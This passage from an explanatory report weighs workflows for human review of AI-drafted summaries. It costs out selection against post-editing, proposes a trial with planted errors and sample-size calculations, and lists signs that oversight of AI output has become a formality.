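If selection prevents 20 errors per 100 summaries, it is worth the extra time for almost any official document, because just sending the councillors a correction could take 20 minutes. If it prevents two, it is worth the time only when an error causes more than about three and a half hours of work.

Even with the same reviewers, the number of errors that selection prevents depends on how often drafts contain them. Suppose selection raises the reviewers' catch rate by 20 percentage points. If every draft contains one error, this prevents 20 errors per 100 summaries, but if only one draft in ten contains an error, it prevents two. As models improve, the same gain in catch rate prevents fewer errors for the same effort, so selection is worth the effort only if the stakes are higher or it gives users the summary they want.

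The 4.1 minutes come from six people and two short news articles. Highlighting an 80-page report might take the officer an hour longer than post-editing. If selection prevented 20 errors per 100 summaries, each prevented error would have to save 5 hours for selection to break even. If it prevented two, each would have to save 50 hours. An officer who has to read the report anyway spends extra time only on marking it. If that takes ten minutes, the break-even times are 50 and 500 minutes. The hour and the ten minutes are assumptions too. If selection introduces as many errors as it prevents, for instance because users leave conditions out of their highlights, it can't make up for the extra time by reducing errors.

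Lijo also applies the measure to a tool that saves time but causes errors. In an experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting averaged 26.2 minutes and got the answer right 60% of the time. Those without AI averaged 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, and few clients would accept that estimate.

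### A procedure for choosing

An office can choose a workflow by answering five questions in order. The procedure combines the evidence on each step with the calculations above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **How often does the model make errors with this kind of source?** The office can find out by checking a sample of drafts. In Taylor and colleagues' project, physicians assessed about one in twenty AI-written notes for omissions, hallucinations, bias and material that didn't belong there. They also rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 5. If repairing the drafts takes as long as writing, people should write the summary themselves.

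2. **What does an error cost?** For a summary that only helps colleagues decide what to read, post-editing with a quick check of names and figures is enough. If an error could close the wrong bridge or harm a patient, a second person should review the text whichever workflow the office uses. Two reviewers who each catch 34% of errors would together catch 56% if their mistakes were independent. They usually aren't, so the second reviewer should have different knowledge or start from the source.

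3. **Does the user have to know the source anyway?** If the officer will have to answer the councillors' questions about the report, they need to read it, and marking passages adds little time. This is the strongest practical reason to select first.

4. **Is the summary for particular readers or for anyone?** A model can usually guess what a general reader wants. It has less chance of guessing that one councillor has promised to keep Mill Lane open to lorries. If a sentence or two can explain what the readers need, a prompt followed by post-editing may do. If the user recognises what matters only on seeing it, highlighting works better.

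5. **How long is the source?** With a few pages, the user can read everything and mark it without suggestions. With a long report, suggestions save time, but the system should cap their number. If nobody has time to read the whole report, the user can write down the readers' likely questions, search the source for the answers, and then post-edit a draft.

The answers can conflict. A long source makes selection slow, but it also makes a post-editor more likely to skip the source. In such cases, the choice should depend on how much harm an error could do. Parker (2026) warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the consequences could be serious if social workers don't properly review what AI transcription tools produce. An 80-page case file would justify hours of reading that a press digest of the same length wouldn't.

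Select-then-review suits the bridge officer because errors would be serious and the councillors have particular concerns and will ask questions. It would work best with a limited number of suggestions and a colleague to read the pages that nobody marked. A communications team that summarises the week's news for all staff would probably do better with post-editing.

An office might also want to stop reviewing altogether once the model seems reliable. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*†, it needs to check about 3/*q*† drafts in a row without finding an error. With Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts of the same kind. The count should start again after a change of model, because the old model's drafts are no evidence about the new model.

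### The missing trial

SUMMHELPER and ONLYSUMM differed in selection, source links and the model, so a better trial would use one current model and vary selection and links separately. Two groups would post-edit, one with links and one without. Two others would select first, again with and without links.

Links are worth considering separately because the evidence on visual aids is mixed. The coloured highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment made students accept more wrong answers. But in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people dealt best with a model's wrong answers when those came with sources but no explanation.

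The participants should be people who write summaries at work. Each would use only one version of the tool and summarise four reports of about ten pages each for a particular reader. The instructions would describe the reader and name six facts that the summary must include. The model would receive the same instructions in every group, because otherwise, as with ONLYSUMM, only the people who select first could influence the draft before the model writes it.

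Each draft would contain one planted fault. Over the four reports, every participant would get a wrong figure, a missing condition, an invented claim and an omission. The omission is essential, since omissions were the only errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test. Each fault would appear equally often in each report, so that an easy report couldn't make one kind of fault seem easy to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) balances its planted errors similarly across copies of each paper, and keeps the number per copy low so that the copies resemble real papers.

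People who select first will all get different drafts, which makes it hard to plant the same fault in each. The six required facts solve most of this problem. The system would ensure that every draft included all six, and software would then alter or delete one, or insert a prepared false sentence. The researchers should also count the model's own errors before planting any, in case selection leads to better drafts.

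The trial would measure six outcomes:

- **Catch rate.** Graders who don't know which version a participant used check whether the fault is still in the final text.
- **Needless edits.** The graders count changes to statements that were already right, and note which changes made them wrong.
- **Coverage of chosen content.** After handing in a summary, participants see 20 facts from the report and tick those they wanted to include. The graders check how many are there. Asking earlier would make the post-editors select content too.
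- **Felt control.** Participants rate SUMMHELPER's two statements about control for the version they used, without comparing it to another.
- **Confidence.** Participants estimate how many errors remain in their text, which the graders can compare with the real number.
- **Time.** The clock runs from opening the source to handing in the summary, and a log separates reading, marking and checking.

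Confidence and catch rate need separate measures because one can change without the other. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. People's trust in a draft can also change without changing how they edit it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers trusted a model's answers less when they saw which claims had evidence behind them, but they edited the answers in much the same way as with ordinary citations.

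The number of participants depends on how large an effect the trial should detect. A catch rate of 34% is a reasonable starting point, since it is close to what the physicians achieved with faulty replies to patients. Suppose that selection raises it to 54%, which is an assumption. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.54 × 0.46) / (0.54 − 0.34)² ≈ 93 errors.

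Four errors per person would suggest 24 people per group, but that is too few because one person's results tend to resemble each other. A careful reviewer may catch all four errors and a hurried one none. The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that each person catches either everything or nothing. If it is 0.2, the number of errors must rise by a factor of

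1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6.

That makes about 149 errors, or 38 people, per group and 152 people in all, which is manageable but about 25 times the size of the SUMMHELPER comparison. The analysis also has to allow for the resemblance among each person's results. In Lijo's simulation with 16 workers, a method that treated each worker's tasks as unrelated produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time.

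Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 34% to 44%, would take far more people, about 148 per group. Testing whether links help more after selection than in post-editing would take about twice as many people as the basic trial, even if the difference were 20 points.

It would be worthwhile to add a fifth group of 38 people. They would have to read the source before the draft appeared, but wouldn't mark anything. If they caught as many errors as the people who selected text, the benefit would come from reading, and an office could get it without highlighting software.

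The trial's catch rates would not predict catch rates in daily work, where most drafts have no serious fault. For the same reason, *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* treats its test results as a measure of detection under demanding conditions. It found errors in 14.6% of 800 real reports, a lower rate than in the reports prepared for testing. The trial could show which workflow is better, but an office would still have to measure its own catch rate.

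### Signs that review has become a formality

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions and isn't just a procedural step. It is hard to tell from a signature whether that happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that the amount of AI-written code people approve doesn't show how closely they read it or how many faults got through.

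There is no agreed threshold either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls defining standards for effective oversight an open challenge. An office can still watch for changes in its own records. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so seeing one is a reason to compare some finished summaries with their sources before changing anything.

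| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to change if review has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval takes less time than reading the draft | The reviewer wrote part of it | Limit the number of summaries per day |
| Nobody opens the source during review | The reviewer has just read it | Show the full source sentence beside each claim |
| Edits affect only style | The facts are right | Have the reviewer tick off every figure, name and condition |
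| Reviewers add text but never delete any | The draft lacks things only they know | Check a sample for unsupported content |
| Users accept every suggested highlight | The suggestions are good | Hide suggestions until the user has made a first pass |
| Nobody looks at pages the draft doesn't use | Those pages are appendices | Assign a few unused pages to a second reader |
| Nobody ever rejects a draft | The drafts are good | Let reviewers reject drafts without having to justify the delay |
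| Planted errors get through | The errors were trivial | Reduce the workload or improve the display, then test again |

Records of edits are most useful when they separate changes to facts from changes to style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed names, doses and test details as well as the layout. If the officer changes no figure, name or condition for several months, someone should check a few summaries against the report.

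It can also help to check whether users add or delete text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each AI-written note and deleted none. They may have had good reason, since software that listens to a conversation can't record what a doctor saw but didn't mention. The officer's summary should contain only what is in the report, so a long run of additions without deletions would be more suspicious there.

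The pages that a model leaves out of a summary are easy to neglect. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found a similar problem in recruitment, where employers said that managers reviewed the scores that software gave to applicants. When there were many applications, managers were unlikely to look at those with low scores, and sometimes didn't intervene in them at all. The omitted pages are like the low-scoring applications because the reviewer sees only what the software ranked highly.

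A reviewer may also see a fault and let it pass. EDPS notes that people may fail to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. More training in spotting errors won't help an officer who lets them pass because a manager complains about every late summary.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists measures against these problems, including a maximum workload per shift, regular planted anomalies, audits of a fixed share of decisions (10%, for example), and occasional tests of how people decide without the system. The checklist is for systems that make or recommend decisions about people, and it gives no evidence on how well each measure works. Most of the measures would still suit an office that produces summaries.

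When errors are planted in real work, the system has to remove any that the reviewer misses before the summary reaches the councillors. Ten planted errors are also too few to judge one officer by. If the officer catches three, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Pooling the whole team's results over several months gives a more useful figure. It also makes it easier to treat a low catch rate as a fault in the workflow, as EDPS recommends, before blaming the officer.
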